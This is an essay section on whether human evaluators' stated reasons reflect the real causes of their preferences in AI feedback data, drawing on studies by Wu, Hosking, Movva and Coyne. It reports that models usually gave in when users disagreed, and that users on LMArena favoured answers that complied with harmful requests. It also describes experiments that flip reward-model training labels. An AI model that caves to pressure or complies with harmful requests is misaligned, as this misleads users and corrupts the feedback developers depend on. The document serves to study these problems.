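Wu also tested whether language models would be more reliable judges. Fifteen models made a choice and explained it, then received a message calmly stating that they had made the opposite choice. Nine models almost never accepted this claim, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. When the models gave their choice without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These four apparently used their written reasons as a record they could check. Even with written reasons, however, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time when the user disagreed and asked it to reconsider.

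In a third experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for one model, while halving it for the other took 32.6%. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer could easily miss the problem. The experiment measures the damage from wrong labels, but not how common they are. The participants had made their choices before the swap, so failing to recognize a choice later doesn't make it wrong.

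### How giving reasons changes a judgment

Even if a written reason has no effect on a choice already made, knowing that one is required may change how people choose. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted and rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. The researchers' explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit.

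Asking for reasons had the opposite effect on judgments of web pages. Kutlu and colleagues found that requiring an excerpt makes relevance judgments more reliable. Their work extended *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), for which McDonnell and colleagues collected about 10,000 such judgments.

The two tasks differ in what counts as a reason. Looking for an excerpt makes the worker read the page more closely, and a page without a suitable excerpt is probably irrelevant. The students had no passage to quote from a jam, so they had to name qualities such as sweetness or texture, which may have had little to do with how much they enjoyed it. It is debatable whether experts are the right standard for taste, but a shift that large suggests that listing reasons changed the ratings considerably.

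For a factual question, it makes sense to ask evaluators for evidence before they choose. If they first have to find a date in a source article, for example, they are less likely to be swayed by a neat layout. For a poem or a joke, it is probably safer to record the choice first and ask for reasons afterwards. Otherwise, an evaluator may prefer the poem with more imagery because "more imagery" is easier to write than why the other poem is moving. Even then, evaluators who know they will have to justify their choice may pick whichever response is easier to defend. A developer could test for this by requiring reasons from a random half of the evaluators and comparing the two groups' choices.

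### Comparing stated reasons with inferred ones

Researchers can also look for causes in the choices themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a 2023 preprint, Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones. Tone partly affected how many factual errors evaluators thought an answer contained, and they missed errors more easily when the answer sounded confident. The models are now old, but the result shows how a sincere reason can mislead. An evaluator persuaded by a confident tone may write that the answer is accurate, which hides the real cause of the choice and may also be false.

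Hosking and colleagues chose in advance which qualities to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds such qualities automatically. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network represents the difference with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. GPT-5 reads examples and writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

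On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. Evaluators for HelpSteer2-Preference rarely mentioned style in their comments, but the size of the LMArena effects suggests that style may have influenced their choices anyway, although the evaluators and instructions were different.

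Movva and colleagues compared the features with people's own explanations using Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four answers, and 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation. Human auditors checked the quality of the explanations.

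A language model checked 5,000 of these explanations for any of the roughly four features that applied to each pair. It found at least one in 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked for four randomly chosen features that did not apply. In one match, an evaluator preferred a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the method had also identified the list as a difference.

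This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that people know what caused their choices. An explanation counted as a match if it mentioned a feature on which the answers differed, whether or not that feature had influenced the choice. Direction didn't matter either, so praise for a list would match a feature describing the absence of lists. The 60.4% mainly shows that people often describe real differences between answers. The remaining explanations were not necessarily wrong, since some were too brief to match and the features don't cover everything. For example, one evaluator praised a plot outline for its structure, while the feature concerned time management.

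Causes inferred from statistics can mislead too. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read examples, they found that the advice was often irrelevant, such as a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand for someone who had asked for elegant outfits. The win rate alone could suggest instead that the evaluators didn't care about the environment, though 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left. A written comment such as "I asked what to wear, not how to shop sustainably" would have explained the pattern.

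### Three uses of a reason

How much the doubt about stated reasons matters depends on what a developer wants from them.

The reasons evaluators state may not be what caused their choices, which is a serious problem if a developer uses them as evidence of the causes. If 60% of justifications mention accuracy and 5% mention tone, accuracy didn't necessarily have twelve times the influence, because evaluators may not notice the effect of tone or may consider it a poor reason to give. To measure that effect, the developer could show evaluators two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. Stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test.

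A reason can also serve as a claim about the answer, and then it matters little whether it was the evaluator's real reason. "A gives 1923, but the article has 1932" is true or false whatever led the evaluator to choose B, and a developer can check it and correct the model. The participant who praised the false answer about Lucifer made a claim that fails such a check. Rewarding a model for matching human reasons also treats them as claims about the answers. The method therefore depends on the claims being true and important, but not on evaluators knowing why they chose an answer. An evaluator who is looking for something to write may pick a fault that is real but trivial.

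Evaluators can even use claims to point out what every answer lacks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, but if every answer is secular, a preference label can only identify the best secular one. An evaluator could write that all of them ignore the user's religion. This gap may be common. In a survey of 15,000 people, the values in 21 models' English answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

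Finally, a developer may require reasons to make raters take more care, even if nobody reads them. This works if the judgments improve, whether or not the reasons accurately describe how the raters reached them. The relevance judgments improved even when the researchers ignored the excerpts, but the jam experiment suggests that requiring reasons can make judgments of taste worse.

### When a reason should bind the developer

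A developer who has checked a reason may still disagree with it, for instance when an evaluator objects to a joke the developer likes. Coyne distinguishes three roles for evaluators, which differ in how free the developer is to overrule them. In the extension role, evaluators apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, they provide information about facts or about a community's views, and ignoring it would be irrational. In the authority role, they have the standing to settle a question, and the developer has reason to comply even when unconvinced.

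Coyne writes about evaluators' judgments in general, but the distinction also helps with their written reasons. The first two columns below follow Coyne's recommendations, and the third applies them to reasons:

| Question | Recommended role | What a written reason can do |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, possibly with evidence of what customers like | Show whether the evaluator understood the developer's style |
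| Is the medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Require a correction if it proves true, even if only one evaluator gives it |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | Add to a picture of how many people object, and why |
| Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | Explain a group's decision, without binding anyone by itself |

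A single evaluator's reason carries the most weight when it states a fact, because the developer has to take that fact into account even if it isn't really why the evaluator chose the answer. When evaluators judge offensiveness, "I find this insulting" can be good evidence of a reaction even if the person is wrong about what caused it. But one such report shows little about how a community would react, so the developer needs reports from a representative group.

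Coyne argues that a lone evaluator has no authority, and that a group can have it only if its members are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. OpenAI's collective alignment project did not meet the last condition, since the company adopted some of the public's proposals and set others aside. When a group does have authority, its stated reasons may still not be its real ones, so a developer who follows its explanations instead of its votes may end up with a policy the group would have rejected.

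In many LMArena pairs, one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs before training a reward model, which raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% with no loss in overall performance. Reversing the labels is legitimate by Coyne's criteria, because visitors to a website are not a representative body and nobody agreed to be bound by their choices. Those choices are still good evidence of what the users like, and a developer who needs that information should keep the original labels.

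The wording of the question affects which role evaluators think they have. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with asking whether most people would find an answer offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. Many instructions leave this open. OpenAI told the evaluators for InstructGPT to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Some may have applied company policy and others their own views. Their labels would not show which standard they used, but written reasons can. If some evaluators write "This breaks the rule on medical advice" and others write "My mother would be upset by this", they are answering different questions, and the developer can see that the instructions need to be clearer.
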